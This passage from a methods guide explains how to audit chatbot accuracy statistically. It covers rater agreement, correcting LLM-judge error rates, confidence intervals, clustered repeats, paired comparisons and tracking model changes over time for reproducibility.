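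The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure called AC1 that avoids this drop. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on answers they find hard to judge, so their agreement on easy answers is not due to chance. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the raters call wrong. In the example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 0.164, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164) ≈ 0.90.

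The same verdicts therefore give 0.51 or 0.90, depending on the measure. AC1 can also hide a serious problem, because it can be high even when the raters never agree on an error. If both raters passed the same 92 of 100 answers and each flagged four that the other had passed, AC1 would be 0.91, while kappa would be slightly below zero.

For this reason, an auditor should publish the table of verdicts along with either measure. In the example, the error rate is 5% if both raters must flag an answer, 13% if one is enough, and 9% by either rater's own count.

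*Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) includes such tables for a chatbot that answers questions about public services in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. Two analysts who had not helped to develop it judged 380 real exchanges in four audits, and their agreement, measured by AC1, was above 0.94. The system answered 89% of queries from fixed templates, so errors may have been rare, which would make a high AC1 easy to reach.

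### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can rate far more answers than an auditor could pay people to read, but it makes mistakes. To find out how often it is right, the auditor needs people to rate a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

The share of correct verdicts is a poor test of a judge when most answers are right. ISD's judge for leading questions, for example, was an estimated 92–100% accurate. But the chatbots refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers, so a judge that passed every answer would have been about 91% accurate. It is more useful to measure a judge's sensitivity (the share of wrong answers it flags) and specificity (the share of right answers it passes).

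The auditor should measure both on answers that weren't used to write the judge's instructions. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) describes how the creators of Search Arena, a collection of real queries to AI search tools, used GPT-4.1 to sort queries by purpose. They adjusted its instructions on 100 queries, then compared its labels with people's on a separate sample of 150 and got a kappa of 0.81.

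With sensitivity and specificity, the auditor can correct the judge's error rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let θ be the true error rate. The judge flags wrong answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and right answers at a rate of 1 − specificity. The share of all answers that it flags is therefore:

flagged = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

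Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of answers as wrong, and that it catches 80% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of right ones (its specificity). The estimated true error rate is then (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 143 are wrong, and the judge flags 114 of those along with 86 right ones. An auditor who published all 200 flagged answers as errors would be mistaken about 86 of them. Having people check the flagged answers would remove these false alarms but not recover the 29 errors the judge missed, so the measured error rate would be about 11%.

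The correction is only as precise as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity in the example were 85%, the same 20% would imply a true rate of about 8%, and if it were 95%, a true rate of 20%. Measuring a specificity of 90% to within 6 points takes human ratings of about 100 right answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a way of choosing answers for people to rate that makes the interval narrower. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is hardly better than guessing, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to only slightly more than 1 and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

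The formula also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on all the answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% on 164 pairs of points, used these figures to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledged that this assumed constant reliability. That assumption is risky in a chatbot audit. If the judge had a specificity of 85% for one chatbot and 90% for another and flagged 20% of both chatbots' answers, the true rates would be about 8% and 14%. The auditor should therefore measure the judge's reliability separately for each product and language.

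Another method avoids the assumption but requires people to rate a random sample of the audit's own answers. The auditor takes the share of all answers that the LLM judge flags as wrong and adds the average difference between the human and LLM verdicts in the sample. Suppose the judge flags 20% of all 2,000 answers and 20% of a random sample of 200, while people find that 14.5% of the sample is wrong. The difference is −5.5 points, so the corrected rate for the whole audit is 14.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more general version. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts to make the estimate as precise as possible. All these methods treat the human verdicts as correct, so if people disagree about which answers are wrong, the corrected rate is uncertain too.

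### Do the cited sources support the answer?

To check a citation, a rater opens the link and looks for the claim on the page. The page may support the claim, contradict it, not mention it or fail to open, and each outcome needs its own code. The rater should save a copy of the page on the day of the test, because the page may change.

The EBU study found several kinds of faulty citations. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK plausible links to pages that did not exist. Asked about the "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three of them. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with a quote's accuracy.

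An auditor can report the share of claims that have at least one supporting source, or the share of links that support the claim beside them. Adding irrelevant links to an answer lowers only the second figure. Raters should also judge support separately from accuracy, because a source can support a false claim. For example, ChatGPT made a mistake about a Georgia county's congressional district that also appeared on the site it cited.

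A rater who confirms that a source contains the claim must still decide whether the source is trustworthy. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to make this judgment for an Icelandic chatbot about the European Union, ahead of a referendum in August 2026. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions, once from the service's own archive of expert articles and once by searching the web. The experts scored each answer on seven criteria and separately flagged any source they considered unfit.

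The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged archive articles far less often, and only for being out of date. A web answer's fluency and relevance did not indicate whether its sources were sound, so a single overall verdict could easily have missed the problem. Listing trusted websites in the model's instructions raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%. The 35% is another "any error" rate, so it depends partly on how many sources each answer cited.

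Allaham and Diakopoulos tested whether AI had written the pages that chatbots cite. They typed 712 queries about politics, health and the environment into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. It classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. An AI-written page can be accurate, so this is not an error rate. Pangram can also miss AI-written pages and wrongly flag human-written ones. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written pages and caught every AI-written one, the true share would be about 12%.

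## How many questions and repeats are enough?

In the AI Democracy Projects' January 2024 test, 5 of GPT-4's 26 answers were inaccurate, or about 20%. Another 26 questions of the same kind might have produced three errors or eight. A confidence interval gives the range of true error rates compatible with such a result. Auditors usually report a 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples.

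### The interval for an error rate

Suppose an auditor draws n questions at random from the target population and asks each one once. If the chatbot's true error rate is θ, the observed rate p will vary from sample to sample around θ. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), and about 95% of samples give a p within 1.96 standard errors of θ. The auditor doesn't know θ, so the usual shortcut puts p in its place:

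p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For GPT-4 this gives 19% ± 15 points, or 4% to 34%.

The shortcut is unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the shortcut's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which keeps θ in the standard error and finds every θ that fits the data. If GPT-4's true error rate were 8.5%, the standard error would be 5.5 points, and the observed 19% would lie 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 38%, the standard error would be 9.5 points, and 19% would lie 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval therefore runs from about 9% to 38%. The general formula, with z = 1.96, is:

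(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Gemini got more than 60% of the same questions wrong. For 16 errors out of 26, the interval is 43% to 78%, which doesn't overlap with GPT-4's. So 26 questions were enough to show that GPT-4 did better than Gemini, but not enough to tell whether GPT-4 fails one time in ten or one time in three.

An auditor who wants a margin of error of m needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² questions, where p is the expected error rate. For an error rate near 15% and a margin of 3 points, that is about 540 questions. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

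If the auditor samples each type of question separately and weights the results, the standard error is the square root of the sum of W² × p(1 − p)/n over the types, where W is each type's share of real questions. In the earlier example with 200 routine and 200 hard questions, the weighted error rate of 11.2% has a margin of error of 2.6 points.

These intervals cover only random sampling error, not mistakes by raters or a sampling frame that leaves out common questions. Experts chose the 26 questions put to GPT-4, so its interval describes, at best, its accuracy on other questions that the same experts might have written.

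### When an audit finds no errors

States United found no false claims in 402 answers. The shortcut formula would give an error rate of 0% ± 0 points, which would wrongly imply that the chatbots never make mistakes.

It is better to ask how high the true error rate could be. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the audit would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one error. For 402 answers, the upper bound is 3/402, or about 0.7%.

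But the 402 answers cover only about 30 questions, each asked roughly a dozen times across three set-ups. If the answers to each question are either all right or all wrong, the audit contains only about 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 3/30, or 10%. The correct upper bound is between 0.7% and 10%, depending on how much the answers to the same question vary.

Leaving out the 79 or more answers that contained only links raises the lower of the two bounds to 0.9%. The 10% bound doesn't change, because ChatGPT answered the same questions in prose.

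The rule also applies to repeats of one question. If a chatbot declined a dangerous question in all 100 of RAND's runs, it probably answers that question less than 3% of the time.

### More questions or more repeats?

An audit's error rate would change if the auditor drew different questions, and it could also change if the auditor asked the same ones again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two kinds of variation. Let x be the probability that the chatbot gets a particular question wrong. If the auditor asks Q questions R times each, the variance of the measured error rate (its standard error squared) is:

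(variance of x between questions + average of x(1 − x) / R) / Q

More repeats shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both.

The first term's share of the variance of a single answer is called the intraclass correlation, or ρ. If ρ is 1, the chatbot gets each question either always right or always wrong, and repeats add nothing. If ρ is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new question. With this definition, the standard error becomes:

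√(p(1 − p)/(QR)) × √(1 + (R − 1)ρ)

The expression 1 + (R − 1)ρ, called the design effect, is the variance divided by what it would be if the same number of answers were independent. Survey statisticians use it when they interview several people from the same household or village, who tend to give similar answers.

For example, suppose the error rate is 15% and ρ is 0.6. If the chatbot gets a question wrong once, it then has a 66% chance of getting it wrong on the next run. The margins of error are:

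| Questions | Runs of each | Answers | Design effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1 | ±4.0 points |
| 300 | 3 | 900 | 2.2 | ±3.5 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 6.4 | ±3.2 points |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 1 | ±2.3 points |

With 300 questions, no number of repeats can bring the margin below 3.1 points. To estimate the overall error rate, an auditor who can collect 900 answers should therefore ask 900 different questions once each.

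Once the results are in, the auditor can calculate the margin without ρ by working out the share of wrong answers for each question, taking the standard deviation of those shares, dividing it by √Q and multiplying by 1.96. Treating all 900 answers as independent would understate the margin, giving ±2.3 points instead of ±3.5.

The auditor needs ρ to plan an audit and can estimate it from a small pilot. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on maths problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. A pilot on other questions predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. The prediction was this accurate only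 after Qiu allowed for the limited number of templates available, because the plain design effect was 13–21% too low.

Coding tasks from the same software project had much less in common, with a ρ of about 0.03. An auditor therefore shouldn't use a ρ measured on a different kind of test. The 0.6 in the example is only an illustration, and the true value for voters' questions could be higher or lower.

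### Clustering in published audits

Answers can also cluster when several chatbots get the same question, or when several prompts concern the same false claim. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, each of the 150 ordinary voter questions got 12 answers, and about 15% of all answers were outdated or inaccurate. If errors fell at random, the chance of a given question having seven or more would be about 1 in 1,500, so the audit would probably contain no such question. It contained four, which means the models tend to fail on the same questions.

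The table shows how much this could matter in three audits. The published accounts don't give ρ, so the last column assumes a fairly low value of 0.2.

| Result | How the answers cluster | Margin if independent | Margin if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues: 12% of 900 English answers outdated or inaccurate | 150 questions, 6 models | ±2 points | ±3 points |
| NewsGuard, August 2025: 35% of 300 answers repeated a false claim | 10 claims, 30 answers each | ±5 points | ±14 points |
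| Ramaswamy and colleagues: 52% of 64 answers under-triaged an emergency | 4 vignettes, 16 variants each | ±12 points | ±24 points |

The ISD result changes little because it is based on 150 questions. NewsGuard's 15-point rise between July and August 2025 has a margin of error of 18 points if ρ is 0.2 and each month had about 300 answers, so the choice of claims could explain the whole rise. For ChatGPT Health, even ±24 points is probably too narrow, since most of the errors came from the asthma cases.

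No formula can fully make up for having only four vignettes. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for clustering also gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave 95% intervals that contained the true score close to 95% of the time. Similarly, when Qiu repeatedly resampled whole templates, the 95% intervals from ten templates contained the true score only 85% of the time.

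### When repeats are still worth it

An auditor needs repeats to make a claim about a single question or a single matched pair. For example, a newspaper reporting that a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline for Michigan should know whether the chatbot does so every time or one time in twenty.

When the list of questions is complete, repeats are also the only way to get more information. An auditor who wants to know how well a chatbot gives the registration deadline for each of the 50 states, in one fixed wording, has no other questions to generalise to. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, uses statistical models to separate the sources of variation and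 estimate how hard each question is. As the trade site ExecutiveGov explains, the report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" across a wider population of similar questions. Auditors should state which of the two their margin of error refers to.

Consistency can matter in its own right. If a chatbot gives two neighbours different dates for the same deadline, at least one of them has the wrong date, even if the overall error rate is low. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to NIST based on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, argues that evaluators should make reliability a separate goal from accuracy.

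Cost is another reason. Writing a new question and its reference answer takes far longer than asking an old question again. If preparing a question costs C and collecting and rating each answer costs c, the most efficient number of runs is:

R = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With 30 minutes per question, 5 minutes per answer and a ρ of 0.6, this gives two runs. With the same times but a ρ of 0.2, it gives about five. Harvey and colleagues similarly advise setting the number of repeats by how much the answers vary, as they did with Rufus.

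De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the differences they found between models are indicative rather than exact, because they ran each prompt only once. The warning is sound for any single question, but single runs don't make the margin of error for an overall rate too small. The results already vary with both the questions and the chatbot's randomness, although the auditor can't tell how much each contributes.

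An auditor who uses an API could try to reduce repeats by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study and can make the estimate less precise. For example, suppose a model's chances of answering different true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

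### How large a difference can the audit detect?

To compare two products, the auditor should decide beforehand what difference would matter and how often the audit should detect it. Researchers commonly aim for a statistical power of 80% while accepting a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists. If each product gets its own independent sample of questions, and the true error rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of questions per product is:

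n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For error rates of 10% and 15%, n is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680. Smaller differences take many more questions:

| True error rates | Questions per product |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

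With only 150 questions per product, the audit would distinguish a 10% rate from a 15% rate about a quarter of the time. At that size, an observed gap must exceed about 7.5 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate the true 5-point gap by at least half. Journalists are more likely to report a striking gap than a null result, so small audits can lead readers to overestimate how much chatbots differ.

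### The gain from asking every product the same questions

Some questions are hard for every chatbot, so if two products get different questions, one may do worse only because it got more of the hard ones. Asking both the same questions removes this source of chance, provided the auditor also compares the two products' answers question by question.

In the ISD audit, GPT-5.5 answered 134 of 150 English questions accurately and completely, and Gemini answered 126. The report gives only these totals, so suppose that 15 questions were right only for GPT-5.5 and 7 only for Gemini:

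| | Gemini right | Gemini wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 right | 119 | 15 | 134 |
| GPT-5.5 wrong | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | 126 | 24 | 150 |

The 128 questions on which the chatbots did equally well can't show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 22, called discordant pairs. If the products were equally good, each of the 22 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is:

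z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (15 − 7)/√22 ≈ 1.71

If the two products were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time. This probability, the p-value, is above the usual 5% limit, so the audit can't establish that GPT-5.5 is better. Ignoring the pairing would raise the p-value to 17% and widen the margin of error for the 5.3-point difference from 6.1 to 7.7 points.

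The conclusion depends on the assumed counts. If GPT-5.5 had got 10 questions right that Gemini missed, and Gemini had got 2 right that GPT-5.5 missed, the totals would be the same but the p-value would be about 2%. Researchers can request the full data from De la Fuente and colleagues and count the actual pairs, both for the two models and for English and Spanish. If Grok got 30 questions right only in English and 15 only in Spanish, for example, its 10-point drop in Spanish would be significant, with a p-value of about 3%.

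Correspondence studies produce the same kind of data. Of the discordant job ads in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, 111 favoured white applicants and 46 favoured Black ones. For these counts the test gives a z of 5.2, which would almost never occur by chance.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and up to 100 pairs. The formula above exceeded the 5% false-alarm rate in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The "exact" version, which textbooks often recommend for small samples, was so cautious that it often missed real differences. A compromise called the mid-p test never exceeded 5% and detected nearly as many differences as the formula. For the 15 and 7 pairs, it gives a p-value of about 9%, as the formula does.

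Asking both chatbots the same questions reduces the number of questions an audit needs. If their error rates are 10% and 15%, and exactly one of them is wrong on 15% of questions, about 460 questions are enough to detect the difference, compared with 680 for each chatbot in separate samples. The saving depends on how often the chatbots fail on the same questions, which is hard to predict, but the auditor can estimate it from a pilot.

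Repeats become more valuable in a paired comparison. Pairing cancels much of the variation between questions, so most of the remaining variation may come from the randomness of each answer, which averaging over repeats can reduce. Wang gives the example of a 164-question coding test on which a model scores 50%. With unpaired single runs, two models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. To do both, the auditor averages each product's repeats on each question, subtracts one product's average from the other's for each question, and calculates the margin of error from the spread of those differences.

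Wang studied coding and maths tests, where models of similar overall ability tend to succeed on the same questions. Chatbots that search the web for voting rules may overlap less in the questions they get right, which would make the gain smaller.

### Rankings

Six products form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the auditor tested every pair at the 5% level, at least one pair would appear to differ in about 37% of audits. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a pair counts as different only if its p-value is below 0.33%.

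After this correction, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each still did significantly better than each of the other four models in ISD's English results, even without the gain from pairing. The weakest of these eight results, 84% for Gemini against 66% for Grok, has a p-value of about 0.02%. The other seven comparisons are not significant even before the correction. The data therefore support a top two and a bottom four, but not a ranking from first to sixth.

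Separate margins of error for each product are a poor guide to such comparisons. If two independent rates each have a margin of 5 points, the margin for their difference is about 7 points (√(5² + 5²)). A gap of 8 points is then significant, even though the two intervals overlap. When the products get the same questions, the margin for the difference may be smaller. Wang adds that no single margin per model can work for every comparison, because two similar models may be easy to tell apart but hard to compare with a third that fails on different questions. An auditor who publishes a ranking should therefore give the difference and its margin for each pair.

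Comparisons between subgroups need the same caution. ISD's ten states form 45 pairs, and each state has only 15 ordinary questions. Chance is most likely to have exaggerated the widest gap, which is between Georgia and Ohio. Auditors can limit this problem by choosing a few main comparisons before they see any answers and treating the rest as leads for the next audit.

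## How can an audit be reproduced when the chatbot keeps changing?

An auditor can check someone else's audit by rerunning the analysis on the saved answers, repeating the test on the same version of the chatbot, or repeating it on the product as it is today. People call all three "reproducing" the audit, but each one tests something different.

Rerunning the analysis shows whether the error rate follows from the answers. A second team can redo the calculations, apply a stricter definition of failure, or have its own raters judge the answers. These checks don't require the company's help, and they work just as well years later.

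Auditors can repeat a test on the same version of a chatbot to see whether new answers give the same result, but that version is often unavailable. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which examined software engineering studies that used commercial models, could run the code of only five and counted the other 64 as not reproducible. Most of the obstacles were common in that field, but model withdrawal was specific to commercial products. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available.

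A model can also change while keeping its name. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the label "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so users could not tell which version they had. Names that include a date are meant to solve this problem. To test them, the researchers sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code that OpenAI says identifies the set-up behind each answer. Across 69,600 answers, each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even when the name included a date. A new code doesn't prove that the model behaves differently, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. But an auditor can't use the code to show that two tests reached the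 same system.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found that a model's behaviour had changed although its name had not. The study used character-for-character identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026 to ask models how much to invest in start-ups with invented founders. Three of the four original models were no longer available by the original route. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was only about four fifths as large as before.

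Repeating the test on today's product is nearly always possible, and it is the only one of the three that shows what users get now. But a different result doesn't refute the original. Google retested Full Fact's claims this way, so its retest could not show that Full Fact's errors had never happened.

### What to save

| To let others do this | Save this |
|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | Every full answer and its links, the dated reference answers, the raters' instructions and original verdicts, and the calculations |
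| Repeat the test on the same version | The exact prompts, the route, the model name shown, any version code, and all settings, including web search and memory |
| Repeat the test on today's product and explain any difference | All of the above, plus the date, time and place of each answer, the state of the account, screenshots, and copies of the cited pages |

The auditor should save the time of each answer, not just the month of the audit, because a product can change overnight.

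Some details of an audit can't be recovered later. In 2025, Facchini's software did not store the model name returned with each answer. A year later, the only evidence of which models had answered was the program's code and the companies' billing records, and OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to record a tool's version and the date of use even when they can't see its hidden instructions.

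An audit should also collect whole answers. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, cut answers off after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) to save money. Many answers from models with web search began by restating the question and ended before reaching the point. The cutoff made the answers look more alike than they were and probably hid some changes over time.

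Ideally, auditors publish the chatbots' answers with the report. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicide, includes a completed CHART checklist that shows where to find its full script, model versions and settings. Its transcripts are available only on request, which may be reasonable for such a sensitive subject. Auditors who ask about voting have little reason to withhold transcripts, except for questions they are keeping secret for the next round.

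### Four reasons for a different result

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot the same 300 voting questions in June and October, and the error rate rises from 12% to 24%. Chance may explain some of the rise. The company may also have updated the chatbot, or the web pages the chatbot searches may have changed. The correct answers may have changed because a state moved a deadline, or the raters may have become stricter.

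The saved answers from June can separate some of these causes. The auditor removes the dates, mixes the June answers in with the October ones, and has the raters judge them all without knowing which are which. The results might look like this:

| Answers | Reference answers | Raters | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | June | June | 12% |
| June | June | October | 14% |
| June | October | October | 17% |
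| October | October | October | 24% |

Only the raters' verdicts differ between the first two rows, so stricter rating accounts for about 2 points. Only the reference answers differ between the second and third rows, so changes in the law account for another 3. Chance and changes to the product and the web account for the remaining 7. An LLM judge needs the same check as human raters, because its developer may have updated it too.

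To measure how much results vary by chance, the auditor asks some of the questions several times within an hour or so, when an update is unlikely, and records how often the verdict changes. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's calculations can vary slightly with the other requests the computer is processing at the same time and with the hardware that handles the request. The auditor can also examine the 7-point difference in the example by comparing the answers question by question. If 37 questions went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, the margin of error is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

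An auditor who asks each question only once can easily mistake random variation for a change in the chatbot. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared the sources that four AI search products cited in repeated answers to the same prompt. Two answers given within 24 hours shared only 32–43% of their combined sources on average, about the same as answers from different days, so most of the apparent day-to-day change was random variation.

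Over weeks, however, the sources do change. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) measured how often chatbots cited each page of a website. Within a two-week period, 63–67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. Ten weeks later, only 14% of it persisted for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity. New sources don't always mean a different answer, though. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after about two months and found that Google's AI summaries shared only 18% of their links with the earlier round, compared with 45% for ordinary search results. The summaries still covered largely the same topics.

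An auditor can check whether cited pages have changed by computing a hash of each one at every round, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) did. A matching hash means the page is the same, but if the hash differs, someone still has to compare the saved copies, because the change could be a new deadline or just a new advertisement.

### Anchor questions and a frozen model

Anchor questions are questions whose correct answers should not change, such as how a state counted its ballots in 2024. The auditor asks the same ones in every round. If errors rise on the anchors, a change in the law can't be the reason. If errors rise only on questions about current deadlines, outdated information is a more likely cause than a general decline in accuracy. The anchors should include some questions that the chatbot gets wrong, so that the auditor can detect improvement as well as decline.

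An open-weight model, whose trained network anyone can download, is an even firmer control. The auditor keeps a copy on a computer they manage, along with the software that runs it and a folder of saved web pages. No company can update this copy, and the saved pages stay the same. The model's answers should therefore vary only by chance, and if they shift noticeably, the cause is probably the auditor's own software.

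Renting the same open-weight model from a hosting company isn't enough to make an audit reproducible, because the hosted model can change too. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They send each service a single letter and record the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its reply, which costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway return those probabilities, and consumer apps don't show them at all.

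The frozen model can also help separate the two possible causes that remain in the example, changed pages and an update to the chatbot. The auditor gives it the official pages as they stood in June, then as they stand in October, and has both sets of answers rated against October's reference answers. If it does equally well with both, the pages probably didn't cause the chatbot's extra errors, and an update becomes the likelier explanation. The test is imperfect because the chatbot chooses which pages to open, so a change in its search tool could lead it to worse pages even if no page changed.

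### What studies of change have found

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the problem widely known in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The size of GPT-4's fall in accuracy depended on the mix of numbers tested. Half were prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite, so it scored about 50%. It would have scored almost 100% on composite numbers alone. The researchers attribute part of the change to the June version not following an instruction to reason step by step. They published all their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can still check this, even though the models are long out of date. OpenAI had labelled the two versions separately, so the study did not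 catch a silent change.

Cen and colleagues looked for unannounced changes to chatbots during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, such as with "I am a Democrat" in front. From 23 July to 12 November, they sent these prompts almost daily to 12 models, including three to which they had added web search themselves. They collected over 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

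The study used two kinds of anchor questions. Some were about stable facts of the election, such as how the process works, and 32 came from general benchmarks unrelated to politics. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far it was from that model's average answer to the same question. A lasting jump in this distance suggests an update.

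They found three such jumps, around 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last coincides with OpenAI's switch to a newer version of GPT-4o, but the other two have no known cause. The jump on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models, as well as the Perplexity model in the study. Rival companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, so the researchers' own software is a possible cause. Querying a frozen model through the same software could have shown whether it was. The changes were mostly small differences in wording, so they are weak evidence of whether the answers became more or less accurate.

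Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) track refusals in a continuing project called AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They selected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the test. Every two weeks they ask models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text, and count the refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The next day, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%.

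Both jumps come from very few pages. Two pages account for the whole rise on abortion. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise on Israel involved about four. The project asks about each page only once in its routine rounds. Even if four pages went from accepted to refused and none went the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven about 12% of the time. The project also tracks 52 categories for several models, so a few striking jumps will appear by chance.

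The researchers therefore ran several pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had accepted that page in the routine rounds. These results show that GPT-4.1 was refusing pages about abortion, but not that refusals had increased, because nobody had run the pages 100 times earlier for comparison. Dai and colleagues conclude only that an increase was likely, and they call any link to the abortion bill then before the Texas legislature speculative.

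*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) provides the best evidence about consumer apps. For 30 days before the 2026 midterms, Vasilyev asked five chatbot set-ups twice a day to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, which directly measures chance variation. Runs on consecutive days differed slightly more, probably because Vasilyev also changed the order of the items each day. An auditor can avoid confusing the effect of order with change over time by shuffling the items for every run.

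Three changes in the products stood out against this background:

- Mistral moved the account to a new interface on 27 September, and the explanations that came with the scores became about three times as long. The only visible sign that day was a renamed menu option.
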